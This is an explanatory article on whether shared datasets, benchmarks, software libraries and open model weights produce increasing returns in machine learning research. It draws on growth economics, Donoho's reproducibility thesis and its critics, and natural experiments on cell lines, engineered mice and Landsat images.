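# Shared tools, benchmarks and datasets as sources of increasing returns in machine learning research

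## What shared research resources are and what increasing returns would mean

A shared research resource is a dataset, benchmark, simulated environment, software library, set of model weights or computing facility that one group provides and many others use. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, depends on such resources. For example, a student who wants to know whether extra training on machine-written text improves a small language model can download a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), a public corpus of machine-written text, and PyTorch, an open software library for training neural networks. With a short script and one graphics card, or GPU, she can have a result within a day. Building the same resources alone would take her years. Training the 2-billion-parameter model in *Puro-2B* (2026)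 from scratch took a small lab about 22,500 GPU-hours, or two and a half years on a single card, and cost under $5,090. The corpus from *It's All Training* (2026) took 6,144.6 GPU-hours on faster data-centre cards, plus about 9,900 more for development runs. The total for PyTorch is harder to estimate, because many programmers worked on it over many years.

Each of these takes a fixed amount of work, which a team must do before its first result, however many results follow. When one group does that work and publishes it, everyone else can skip it, and research takes less effort. It is much less clear whether the shared resource also makes each further month of work more productive than the last. The answer affects how much a funder should be willing to spend on such resources, both in machine learning as a whole and in AI safety research, the smaller field that studies how to keep AI systems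 from doing harm.

### Six kinds of resource

A dataset is a collection of examples in a form that a program can read, often with the right answers, or labels, attached. TIMIT, a speech dataset that researchers first received on CD-ROM in 1988, holds 6,300 recorded sentences, ten from each of 630 speakers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that a dataset supplies an algorithm with data, but the choice of examples and labels also determines which problem researchers end up solving.

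A benchmark is a shared task with fixed test data and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. In MNIST, for example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the metric is accuracy, and the best methods now reach about 99.87%. MNIST is therefore saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them.

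A simulated environment is a program in which a learning system acts and then observes what its action did. A common example is an emulated Atari console, where the system presses the buttons and the game score measures how well it is doing. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, relies on environments much as image recognition relies on datasets, except that an environment produces new data for as long as the system keeps acting in it.

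A software library is code that other programs can use. PyTorch, for example, calculates which way to adjust each parameter in a network to reduce the error, so a researcher can describe a network in a few lines without doing the calculus by hand. Hardt and Recht count high-quality open software and benchmark datasets among the most important advances in deep learning in the decade before they wrote.

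Open weights are the trained parameters of a model, which its makers publish so that others can run, inspect and modify it. Starting from open weights can take far less computing than training a model from scratch. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the time to build a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch at about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which is close to 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists a model of more than twice that size for South-East Asian languages. Its makers started from Meta's open Llama weights and continued the training, using about 76,000 GPU-hours. The model built from scratch took about eighteen times as many GPU-hours, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in purpose and the GPUs were not all of one type.

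Shared research resources include computing power and access to models. A university or government may run a GPU cluster and lend it out by the hour, or a company may let outside researchers query a model hosted on its own servers and sometimes inspect its internals.

### Nonrival goods, public goods and what runs short

How far a resource can spread depends on how one person's use affects others. Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability, and *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the standard definitions. A good is rival if one person's use precludes another's, and nonrival if one person's use in no way limits another's. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the good itself, while excludability also depends on the law and on technology such as encryption. A public good is both nonrival and nonexcludable.

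An open file fits this definition closely. A thousand students can train models on the same corpus at once without leaving less of it for anyone else. Copying does cost something, but Romer's point is that this cost is trivial compared with the cost of creating the original. The cost was less trivial in 1959, when Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs helped to make what Hardt and Recht call the first machine learning benchmark. They recount that he mailed his 1,800 scanned characters across the United States on punch cards, and later offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and shipping. They estimate that fewer than twenty copies ever went out.

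A file that its owner keeps private is still nonrival, but it is not a public good. The weights of a commercial model are an example, since the company could let everyone copy them at almost no cost but chooses not to.

Compute does not fit the definition at all, because it is rival. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of Romer's work, gives a machine and an hour of a doctor's time as typical rival goods. Nobody else could use the 1,024 GPUs during the 56 days they were training Olmo 3. Access to a company's model through its servers is also rival, because every answer occupies a processor for a moment, even though it does not use up the model's weights.

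Maintainers' time is rival too. A library needs people who repair faults, keep it working as other software changes and answer its users. Romer contrasts a design, which exists apart from any person, with the ability to add, which belongs to someone who cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. A maintainer cannot spend the same hour on two users' faults, although a repair, once published, is as nonrival as the rest of the code. So a library can have a million users at no extra copying cost and still decay because too few people maintain it.

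A benchmark's test file is nonrival, but its usefulness as a test can decline as researchers look at their scores, adjust their models and try again, because the models gradually come to suit that particular set of examples. According to Hardt and Recht, with *n* test examples and *k* models chosen in advance, the measured error differs from the true error by at most about √(log *k* / *n*). If each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, the gap can grow to about √(*k* / *n*). For 10,000 examples and 100 models, ignoring constant factors, these gaps are about 2 and 10 percentage points. The larger gap is a worst case, and they report that popular benchmarks have held up much better in practice.

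Whoever builds a public good bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so economists expect underprovision, meaning that users get less of the resource, or less upkeep of it, than they would collectively benefit from. Romer goes further and says that markets cannot supply such goods at all. Machine learning is a partial exception. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) credits Meta, a private company, with producing, sharing and supporting both PyTorch and Llama.

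### Diminishing, constant and increasing returns

Suppose a field adds one researcher-year of work at a time and counts the results after each. The figures below are invented, and the number in brackets is how many results the latest year added.

| Years of work | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| 2 | 18 (8) | 20 (10) | 22 (12) |
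| 3 | 24 (6) | 30 (10) | 36 (14) |
| 4 | 28 (4) | 40 (10) | 52 (16) |

Total output rises in every column, so a growing number of papers is not evidence of increasing returns. The relevant number is the one in brackets. Returns diminish when each added unit of research effort yields less than the one before it, stay constant when it yields the same, and increase when it yields more.

Growth economists often use "increasing returns" in a slightly different sense, to mean increasing returns to scale, which concern what happens when all inputs grow together. Jones uses a factory to explain the link with nonrivalry. A firm can double its output of computers by building a second identical factory, without inventing the computer again. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. A second laboratory likewise needs its own people and GPUs but not its own PyTorch. Sharing can therefore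 produce increasing returns across a whole field, but that does not mean a particular researcher will become more productive from one year to the next.

A falling average can also be mistaken for increasing returns. *It's All Training* divides the GPU-hours used to produce its corpus among the four models trained on it, which comes to about 1,536 each, and notes that the share shrinks with every further model. A fifth model would reduce it to about 1,229, but only because the same total is divided among more models. Training the fifth model would still take as many GPU-hours as training the fourth.

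### One-off and compounding gains

A one-off gain makes research more productive when the resource appears but does not grow afterwards. A compounding gain grows because using the resource produces results or improvements that make the next round of research more productive. For example, a new library might halve the time a laboratory needs for each result, from 20 days to 10. The gain is one-off if the time then stays at 10 days, but it compounds if users repair and extend the library and their work cuts the time per result by a further tenth each year.

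| Year | Results, one-off gain | Results, compounding gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the library | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 15.2 |

The laboratory with the one-off gain has constant returns at a higher level, and only the laboratory whose gains compound has increasing returns. The two are identical in the first year, so even a careful comparison of the year before with the year after cannot distinguish them.

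Jones makes a similar distinction in growth theory. Static increasing returns come from using the existing stock of ideas at a larger scale, and dynamic increasing returns come from using that stock to produce further ideas. In an earlier paper, Jones (2002) describes how a single increase in the share of workers doing research speeds up growth for a while, after which growth returns to its old rate and income stays at a higher level. Anyone who watched only the middle of that period would see acceleration. The spread of a new tool can look the same. If ten laboratories each double their output on adopting the library, and two adopt it each year, their combined output rises from 50 results to 100 over five years and then stops rising. Each laboratory gains only once, but the field's total output looks as if it is compounding until the last laboratory has adopted the library.

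The count can also miss a real compounding gain. Jones allows for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances. If the problems in the example grew harder at the same pace as the library improved, the compounding column would read 10 in every year.

Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, makes the boldest case for compounding. In fields that share data, share code and compete on common challenges, he writes, a researcher can run another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change it and publish the new version for others to change in turn. He calls this a chain reaction, and he thinks all three practices are necessary. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to predict film ratings, had common data and a common score, but the teams did not widely share their code, so the field could not build on their work. If he is right, shared resources raise one another's value, so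 a dataset is more useful where code is already open. His essay relies on long experience and examples rather than measurement, and he concedes that other things, especially computing power, grew over the same years.

### Signs and kinds of evidence

Three signs can help show whether a shared resource produces increasing returns. The first is higher output per researcher, whether in papers, methods that work or progress on a problem that people care about. This is the most direct sign of a gain, but one-off and compounding gains both raise output at first, so only a rise that continues after most of the field has adopted the resource suggests compounding. The second is the arrival of researchers who could not or did not work in the field before. Lower fixed costs should bring in students and poorer institutions, and everyone can use their findings, which are nonrival too. These newcomers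 may still lower average output per researcher if they are less experienced or crowd onto the same few problems. The third sign, and the one most specific to compounding, is later work that builds on earlier work, such as a model that starts from released weights or a dataset that corrects an older one. The earlier work must have made the later work cheaper or better. Citations are a weak measure of this, since a paper can cite a benchmark merely because reviewers expect the comparison.

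No kind of evidence settles all of this. Economic theory can show which assumptions lead to increasing returns, but not whether a given field meets them. A natural experiment, in which a change that researchers did not make affects some cases and not others, allows a causal comparison, but its result may not hold in another science or decade. Case histories, such as those of ImageNet in computer vision or the Protein Data Bank in biology, can trace how one result led to the next. They cannot show what would have happened without the resource, and they mostly cover successes. Publication and usage records cover thousands of papers and downloads, but they don't show how many discoveries resulted. Heavy use may also reflect lock-in, where people stay with a resource because others use it, even though a better one exists. Correlation studies compare the scores of many models on different tests.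 In AI safety the usual measure is the capabilities correlation, the rank correlation across models between a safety benchmark score and a general capability score. A high value is a reason to suspect safetywashing, which means presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, but it does not show what caused either score to rise or whether anyone built on the work. Audits can find wrong labels and code that no longer runs, but not how much those faults set research back. Surveys can identify needs that no record captures, such as when a group drops a project for lack of GPUs, but they depend on who answers and on how well people judge what they would otherwise have done.

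## The economic theory of why sharing could raise research output

A simple model with a fixed cost and a cost per paper shows when a shared resource saves more than it costs and why its benefits can stop growing.

### Spreading a fixed cost

Suppose that each team in a field spends *F* on tools, such as a cleaned dataset and training code. Each paper costs a further *v* for experiments, thinking and writing. A team that writes *k* papers with its tools spends *F* + *kv*, or *v* + *F*/*k* per paper. A field with a total budget of *B* therefore produces *B* / (*v* + *F*/*k*) papers.

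Now suppose one group spends *S* once to build the tools for everybody, and each team spends only *a* on learning to use them. The field has *B* − *S* left for papers, each paper costs *v* + *a*/*k*, and the field produces (*B* − *S*) / (*v* + *a*/*k*) papers.

As an invented example, let *F* be 10, *v* 2, *k* 2, *S* 100 and *a* 1, in units of, say, one person-month. *S* is ten times *F* because tools that strangers can use take more work to build than tools for oneself. Gelman (2024), in *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning*, observes that making an idea reproducible usually takes more care and rigour than getting a paper published. A paper takes 2 + 10/2 = 7 units of work when teams work alone and 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 when they share.

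| Budget | Papers, working alone | Papers, sharing | Papers per unit of budget, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 156 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 28.6 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 142.9 | 360 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1,428.6 | 3,960 | 0.396 |

Sharing raises research output once the budget exceeds about 156. Counting teams gives the same threshold. Each team saves *F* − *a* = 9, so eleven teams save 99, just less than the tools cost, and twelve save 108, which is more than enough to cover them.

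The last column rises towards 0.40 but never passes it. If a field doubles its budget from 200 to 400, its output triples, from 40 papers to 120. If it doubles its budget from 10,000 to 20,000, its output only slightly more than doubles, from 3,960 to 7,960. These are increasing returns to scale, and they fade as the field spreads the cost of the tools over more papers. By the stricter test of output per added unit, returns stop increasing once the field has spent the first 100 units. Those units produce no papers, and each later unit produces 0.4 papers, however large the field becomes.

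The ceiling depends mostly on *v*, the work the tools do not do. Even if the tools took no time to learn, a paper would still cost 2, and the field could produce at most 0.5 papers per unit of budget. The gain also depends on *k*. A laboratory that writes 20 papers with one set of tools already pays only 2.5 per paper on its own, and sharing cuts that to 2.05. The model therefore predicts large gains for small or new teams and modest ones for laboratories that have already spread their fixed costs. It also predicts entry, since a student with a budget of 5 cannot finish the tools alone but can write two papers with shared ones. How *F* compares with *v* in a real field has to be measured, and natural experiments on access to data and materials come closest to doing this.

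### How use can feed back into research

Once the field has paid for the tools, each further unit of budget produces 0.4 papers unless *v* or *a* falls. Returns can therefore keep increasing only if use of the tools lowers *v* or *a*, or makes each paper worth more.

The most direct feedback comes from users who find faults. Gelman describes this process in his own project on survey weights. He and his colleagues first ran the analysis on their own laptops. Their next step is to write code that other people can try to break, followed by a general package if the idea is good enough. He wants more users partly because they will test the method, apply it to new problems and find more ways it can fail, which should lead to repairs. He adds that the process may also show sooner that an idea is a dead end, which also saves later work.

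In the model, such repairs lower *v*. Halving *v* from 2 to 1 would raise the ceiling from 0.40 to about 0.67 papers per unit. But users tend to report the worst faults first, so later repairs may matter less, and some repairs only keep a library working as the software around it changes. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity*, an essay on how far brain imaging can follow machine learning's example, plots the cumulative number of contributors to the field's open software and finds a steady flow of new ones in many projects. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the plot does not measure how much each contribution helped users.

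Results can also become inputs to later research, and Romer built his 1990 growth model on this. In that model, the number of new designs in a year is proportional to the human capital in research multiplied by the number of existing designs. Because designs are nonrival, every researcher can learn from all of them at once, and a researcher with twice as many to learn from produces twice as many new ones. Romer acknowledged that this exact proportion was closer to an assumption than a result. Jones later relaxed it by raising the stock of existing ideas to a power, φ, that need not equal 1. The table shows how many results a researcher produces in a year when the stock is 400, if the same researcher produced 10 a year when it was 100.

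| φ | Results a year, stock of 100 | Results a year, stock of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 |

If φ, the exponent on the existing stock of knowledge, is above zero, researchers become more productive as results accumulate. If it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. A constant number of researchers can keep the stock growing at a constant percentage rate only if φ = 1. A tool that only saves time raises output by the same factor whatever the size of the stock, so it leaves φ unchanged. A shared resource has compounding effects only if it makes earlier results easier to build on.

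Donoho describes how machine learning does this. A researcher can take a published workflow and add a step before or after it, or vary settings that its makers left unexplored and keep the best combination. Either change produces a new workflow that others can alter in turn. Programs already do part of this work, but he expects only small improvements from such automation, which he thinks will quickly use up the value of each idea that a person supplies. If he is right, the compounding still depends on a supply of new ideas, which easier copying does not guarantee.

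### Common standards and lock-in

A third kind of feedback comes from researchers agreeing to use the same benchmark. In 1985 the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed products with network effects, which are worth more to each user when more people use them or something compatible with them. The telephone is the usual example, and a benchmark works in a similar way. If ten papers report scores on one test, a reader can compare 45 pairs of methods. If five papers use one test and five use another, the reader can compare only 20 pairs. An eleventh paper on the common test adds ten comparisons and a twelfth adds eleven, so each paper adds more comparisons than the one before, although the later ones probably matter less.

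A common test also gives credit for any measurable improvement on the best earlier result, whereas *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity* points out that journal reviewers often reject papers for being merely incremental. That credit draws more people into making small improvements, which can add up.

The same force can keep a field using the wrong tool. W. Brian Arthur, another economist, showed how in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. Suppose that laboratories choose between two libraries, A and B, and that each gains one unit for every laboratory already using the one it picks. Half of them prefer A by five units and half prefer B by five, and they arrive in random order. While the libraries have similar numbers of users, each laboratory follows its own preference. Once the order of arrival happens to put either library more than five users ahead, every later laboratory does better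 by choosing it, including those that prefer the other.

Suppose next that A has 50 users and B, which has none, becomes better for everybody by 20 units. A newcomer still gets 50 from A and only 20 from B. All 50 users would gain by moving together, but none would gain by moving first. This is lock-in, and it leaves a field producing less than it could, even though sharing raised its output in the first place.

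Donoho saw a tool spread in a similar way in the analysis of single-cell RNA data, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. A paper in a leading journal used a package called Seurat, which made it very easy to rerun the analysis and apply it to new data. A biologist working with Donoho at first wondered whether to trust the package. A few meetings later, the biologist told him that nobody would take their data seriously unless they presented it with Seurat. After studying some of the competing tools, Donoho concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to reuse, almost regardless of its other merits.

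He suspects a similar bias in machine learning. Deep learning has polished shared code, and researchers neglect older methods based on decision trees, even for ordinary tables of data, where he thinks trees make more sense. If few people enter trees in competitions, nobody learns how well they would have done. Neither case proves lock-in, since Seurat may have been the best choice for most laboratories. The concentration of papers on a few benchmarks is hard to interpret for the same reason.

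### Why a field may not build what it needs

These gains arrive only if somebody pays *S*. In 1954 Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. Buyers of an ordinary good each compare its price with their own benefit. Because everyone uses the same unit of a public good, its cost should be compared with the combined benefits of all its users. If a field must either build a resource or go without it, the resource is worth building when the summed gains exceed *S*.

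In the worked example, 20 teams would each save 9 units, or 180 together, so the field should spend the 100 units needed to build the tools. But a team that built them alone would spend 100 units to save 9. A team that expects the others to build the tools does better by waiting, because it can use them without contributing. If every team reasons like this, the result is underprovision, and the field goes without a resource that would have left it 80 units better off. The shortfall grows with the number of users, because with 200 teams the total gain is 1,800 units while each team still gains only 9.

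Shared tools can still get built in three ways, each with a drawback. A public funder can pay, if it can judge which resources are worth building. The builder can charge a fee, but a fee of 8 would exclude a student who would gain only 5, even though serving that student would cost almost nothing. A laboratory with twelve teams would save 108 and would build the tools for its own use, but it might not publish them, because that would also help its competitors.

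Maintaining a shared tool raises the same problem every year. If a fault sets each of 20 teams back half a unit of work and takes three units to repair, the repair saves the field ten units but saves any one team only half a unit, so no team gains by doing it alone. Career incentives can add to the problem. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity* gives the example of nibabel, a package that reads and writes brain imaging file formats. A great many researchers cannot work without such a package, but the essay notes that file formats are hardly a topic for a PhD thesis.

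### Donoho's case for a jump in pace

Donoho's essay goes further than any of these models. He argues that a field speeds up abruptly once sharing data, sharing code and competing on common challenges have all matured. At that point, a program can call on each with a single line of code, and any team can rerun another's experiment exactly. He calls this frictionless reproducibility and thinks that empirical machine learning, which judges methods by test scores, has come closest to it.

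He argues that once a researcher can reproduce a result with almost no human effort, the time the field needs to adopt a better method also falls almost to zero, as it did with Seurat, and everyone can start from each improvement. He calls this a phase transition, like a material losing all its electrical resistance, and dates a "reproducibility singularity" to the moment when the ingredients come together.

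The fixed-cost model gives a reason to doubt the jump. Suppose a round of research takes 90 days, of which 30 go on reproducing earlier work. Removing those 30 days makes each researcher one and a half times as fast, but any further speedup has to come from shortening the other 60. Donoho answers that the practices also attract many more researchers and make them trust one another's results. He contrasts the growth of models, where each further gain costs far more than the last, with the exponential spread of good ideas through a global population of users. But that spread ends once the field has adopted an idea, so growth continues only if new ideas keep arriving.

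To show that a field needs all three practices, Donoho takes them away one at a time.

| Missing practice | What researchers lack | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | A defined task on which to focus their attention | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | The means to build on one another's methods | The Netflix Prize; US defence contests in biometrics |
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |

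Machine learning researchers test the importance of a component by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Donoho cannot run the same test on whole fields. Clinical research has to protect patients and wait for them to recover or fall ill, so it would probably move more slowly than image recognition even with a common dataset.

Some of his other examples fit the rule badly. He credits decades of challenges with raising face, fingerprint and speech recognition from poor to human level, yet some of the American defence contests let competitors keep their code secret. He attributes the quick design of COVID-19 vaccines to a published viral sequence and shared analysis code, with no leaderboard involved. By his account, the protein-structure contest CASP followed all three practices rigorously for three decades, but results improved gradually until DeepMind entered with "overwhelming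 computational resources". These cases suggest that the three practices together are neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid progress.

Growth in computing power also makes it hard to credit sharing with the progress. Donoho estimates that the world's computing budget grew perhaps 10,000-fold after the smartphone era began, and that graphics chips and better software added a further factor of 1,000. Companies also spent billions of dollars on deep learning. He thinks equal investment in other methods would have improved them too, which weakens the case that deep learning was special. The case for sharing is weakened as much, since the money could have produced much of the progress with less sharing. Donoho would reply that money alone could not have brought in so many contributors. Nobody has separated the effects of money and sharing.

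### The published objections

*Harvard Data Science Review* published the essay with sixteen comments and a reply. In his comment, Gelman accepts the value of the three practices but rejects the sharp threshold, because he thinks every reduction in friction helps a little. If he is right, a field that shares data and code but has no leaderboard should get part of the benefit, which should grow gradually as friction falls, not jump as Donoho expects.

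Gelman also warns that people can share everything honestly and still do bad science. A professor may supervise many students who each need several conference papers a year, all presented as breakthroughs. Gelman doubts that a laboratory can make enough real progress to support so many claims, and the pressure to publish encourages researchers to tune a method to one problem and leave out the details. In terms of the fixed-cost model, making papers easier to produce may increase the number of papers without increasing the number of results.

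Jessica Hullman raises a related doubt in remarks that Gelman prints in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, a blog post about the exchange. She agrees that easy reproduction has driven much of machine learning's success, but finds it hard to tell how much of that success merely reflects methods adjusted to the standard benchmarks. She mentions a graph of certified robustness, the provable resistance of a model to deliberately altered inputs, which had hardly improved in seven or eight years of new methods. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. That is a fair reply to the charge that leaderboards produce only noise, but it leaves open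 whether another way of organising the work would have done better.

Brian Wandell, a pioneer of brain imaging, objects that a field focused on shared data may neglect the harder job of producing new measurements. *Human Brain Mapping at the Singularity* takes up his point, noting that brain imaging still lacks some of the measurements it needs and that analysing existing ones more efficiently cannot supply them. The essay adds that some questions do not fit a common task. For instance, contests in tracing the brain's nerve fibres score methods by their agreement with invasive tracing, which has its own limitations, so the winner may not be the best method for a particular question. The essay still expresses hope that analysis of shared data will expose the gaps and so prompt new experiments.

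A commenter on Gelman's post wrote that companies keep code secret when they expect to gain more from secrecy than from sharing, and that rules protect medical and educational records. The commenter had entered data competitions on Kaggle but grew less interested as organisers hid what the variables meant, eventually giving columns labels such as Var1 to Var400. Such a dataset is formally open but gives outsiders little to build on. Withholding is a harder obstacle than ordinary underprovision because the resource already exists and its owner has a reason not to share it.

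Donoho replied to the commentators in his *Rejoinder to Discussion of "Data Science at the Singularity"* (2024). According to the same reader, who found the original essay naive, the reply emphasises the social and community side of data science. The essay had already argued that shared files and a leaderboard are not enough without a community that cares about the results. This condition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because its defenders can always attribute slow progress in a field with all three practices to the lack of such a community.

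In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) calls frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning. He thinks researchers can often dispense with long statistical checks because a sceptic can run the code. But he regards why it works so well as an open question, and complains that people in the field would rather devise more statistical tests than study it. He suggests an analogy with distributed optimisation, in which many workers each improve part of a common solution.

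Recht is less confident than Donoho that openness will last. Donoho expects the move to frictionless reproducibility to be irreversible, because the infrastructure and the desire for it will both remain. Recht thinks competition over language models could lead companies to stop publishing altogether. He also thinks open weights are only a partial remedy, because not knowing a model's training text limits what researchers can learn from adapting it.

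## Natural experiments on access to data, materials and instruments

The best shared resources attract good researchers anyway, so comparing research that uses a resource with research that does not cannot show what sharing it contributed. Economists have therefore used natural experiments. The strongest of these studies on access to research resources come from outside machine learning and involve cell lines, laboratory mice, satellite images, gene sequences and a video-game sensor.

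### Cell lines and difference-in-differences

Many biologists work on cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. A scientist who wants to build on a published experiment needs the same cells and often has to ask the author for them. The author may want co-authorship in return or refuse to help a rival. The cells may also be the wrong ones. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour had contaminated dozens of widely used lines, so some laboratories had unknowingly been studying her cancer cells.

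A biological resource centre stores cell lines, checks their identity and sells them to any qualified laboratory. The centre does the checking once so that each user doesn't have to repeat it, which spreads a fixed cost much as shared code does. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured how moving cell collections into ATCC affected later research. They studied three collections that moved for reasons apparently unrelated to demand for the cells. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering each gave up a collection in the early 1980s, when the whole institution was short of money. The third moved after its keeper, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a university post in Texas. The keepers had already been exchanging these cells with colleagues, so the move only made access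 easier and more reliable.

Furman and Stern linked each cell line to the paper that first described it and counted that paper's citations before and after the move. Citations in their sample peaked three or four years after publication and then fell, so a simple before-and-after count would mislead. They needed comparison papers with a similar citation pattern but no move. In the working-paper version (Furman and Stern, 2006), they matched each of 108 papers with the article printed just before it in the same journal and, where they could, with the most similar article that the journal published that year. The invented figures below show how the comparison works.

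| | Citations a year, before the move | Citations a year, after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Paper whose cells moved to ATCC | 6 | 6 |
| Comparison paper | 4 | 2 |

The comparison paper's citations fell by half. Without the move, the first paper's citations would presumably have fallen by half too, to 3. They stayed at 6, so the move raised them by 100% relative to that estimate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend if access had not changed. Furman and Stern applied it to all the papers in their sample at once, using a statistical model that compares each paper with its own past and adjusts for its age and the calendar year.

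Before the move, papers whose cells later went to ATCC already drew about twice as many citations as their matches. Over the whole period they averaged 11.1 citations a year, against 2.7 for the neighbouring articles. Much of that roughly fourfold gap existed before the move, so comparing only the averages would overstate ATCC's effect.

In the 2006 estimates, the move raised citations by 135%, or by 46% once the model allowed the deposited papers to follow their own upward trend. A later draft, Furman and Stern (2010), gives a range of 57% to 135%. The effect is positive in all these estimates, but its size depends heavily on the model.

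Lower costs seem to explain part of the rise in citations, which was smaller for cell lines that ATCC sold at higher prices. Trust seems to explain another part. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and by 70% for papers in leading ones, perhaps because readers gained more from ATCC's checks when the journal's reputation offered less assurance. Furman and Stern also roughly estimated that resource centres cut the cost of each citation by a factor of ten.

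The assumption most open to doubt is that the timing of the moves was unrelated to demand. Citations to papers associated with the deposited cells rose slightly two or three years before the transfers began, as one would expect if interest in the cells was already growing. The rise appeared under only some estimation methods, and Furman and Stern advise some caution because of it.

### Engineered mice and new lines of research

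Patents can restrict access even when the material is easy to copy. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont owned or licensed patents on two kinds of engineered mouse. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a chosen gene in one tissue. DuPont restricted how academics could use the mice and claimed rights over later discoveries made with them. In the late 1990s it signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Academics then got a free licence without those claims, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, distributed the mice.

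Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the agreements as a natural experiment, with a design described in an earlier draft (2009). They collected more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a mouse. The agreements affected about a tenth of these mice. The rest, which came from other techniques or spontaneous mutations, formed the comparison group. The researchers counted citations to each paper and recorded who cited it, in which journals, and with which keywords.

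Citations to the newly opened mice rose significantly relative to the others, and most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used many more keywords not previously linked to the mouse, which suggests that researchers were asking new questions with it. The Cre-lox agreement opened mice that had been hard to obtain at all, and it led to more basic research. The Onco agreement covered mice that had been available but required separate licences as researchers moved towards applications, and the increase there came in applied journals.

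Opening a resource could discourage people from making the next one, and Murray and colleagues use a two-stage model to explain when this happens. Suppose each stage of a project succeeds half the time and costs 10 in wages, and the finished project is worth 100. The second stage is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to whoever starts it. If the first researcher has a 60% chance of finding somebody to continue the work, the first stage is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 2. Suppose openness lets the second researcher keep an extra 10 of the value, leaving 30. If nothing else changed, the first stage would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 − 10 = −1, and nobody would begin. But openness also makes the first researcher's work easier to find and use. If the chance of a successor rises to 90%, the first stage is worth 3.5, more than before. These numbers are invented, and we need evidence to know which effect is larger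 in practice. In the 2016 results, the creation of new engineered mice did not fall.

That finding partly addresses the worry about underprovision, at least where academics build the resource and earn their reputation from its use. It may apply less well to a company that depends on licence fees.

The comparison group is the weak point in this design, because Cre-lox was a relatively new technique in the 1990s and its popularity might have grown faster than that of older kinds of mouse even without the agreement. A geneticist with twenty years' experience counts as a "new researcher" if she had never cited that particular mouse, so the result shows that people moved between lines of research, but not how many joined the field.

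### Landsat images and who gained from them

NASA began launching the Landsat satellites in 1972, and they have built the longest continuous record of the Earth's surface from space. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 for an image and forbade buyers to share it. When the government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free.

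In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) calculate how the 1995 changes to image prices and sharing rules affected a typical study. Such a study covers three areas and needs at least two images of each to detect change. Those six images cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards, and a team could now get them free from colleagues who already had them. Image files had always been nonrival, but the ban on sharing had forced each team to buy its own copies.

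They gathered about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors and matched the places named in them to blocks of land about 115 miles square, each the size of one Landsat image. Some blocks had many good images by 1985, while others had few because of clouds and technical faults. Cheaper access should matter more where there was more to buy, so they compared blocks with above-average coverage with the rest, before and after 1995.

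Publications about the well-covered blocks grew roughly threefold relative to the others, and highly cited publications grew sixfold. Both started from a low base, since the average block appeared in about 0.15 papers a year. Nagaraj and colleagues point out that the threefold figure compares two groups of blocks and does not measure the growth of Landsat research worldwide. Some of the extra papers may have replaced work the same scientists would have done on other topics. But the poorly covered blocks also became cheaper to study, which would make the estimate too low.

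Their comparison is only valid if interest in the two groups of blocks would have grown at the same rate without the change. To test this, they left out China, where publications were growing quickly. They also checked whether the well-covered blocks had received more new images after 1995, which could have explained the growth, and compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science. The result held each time. However, clear skies are not randomly distributed, and dry regions may have drawn more attention in the 1990s for unrelated reasons. The study also cannot separate the effect of the lower price from that of the freedom to share, because both came at once.

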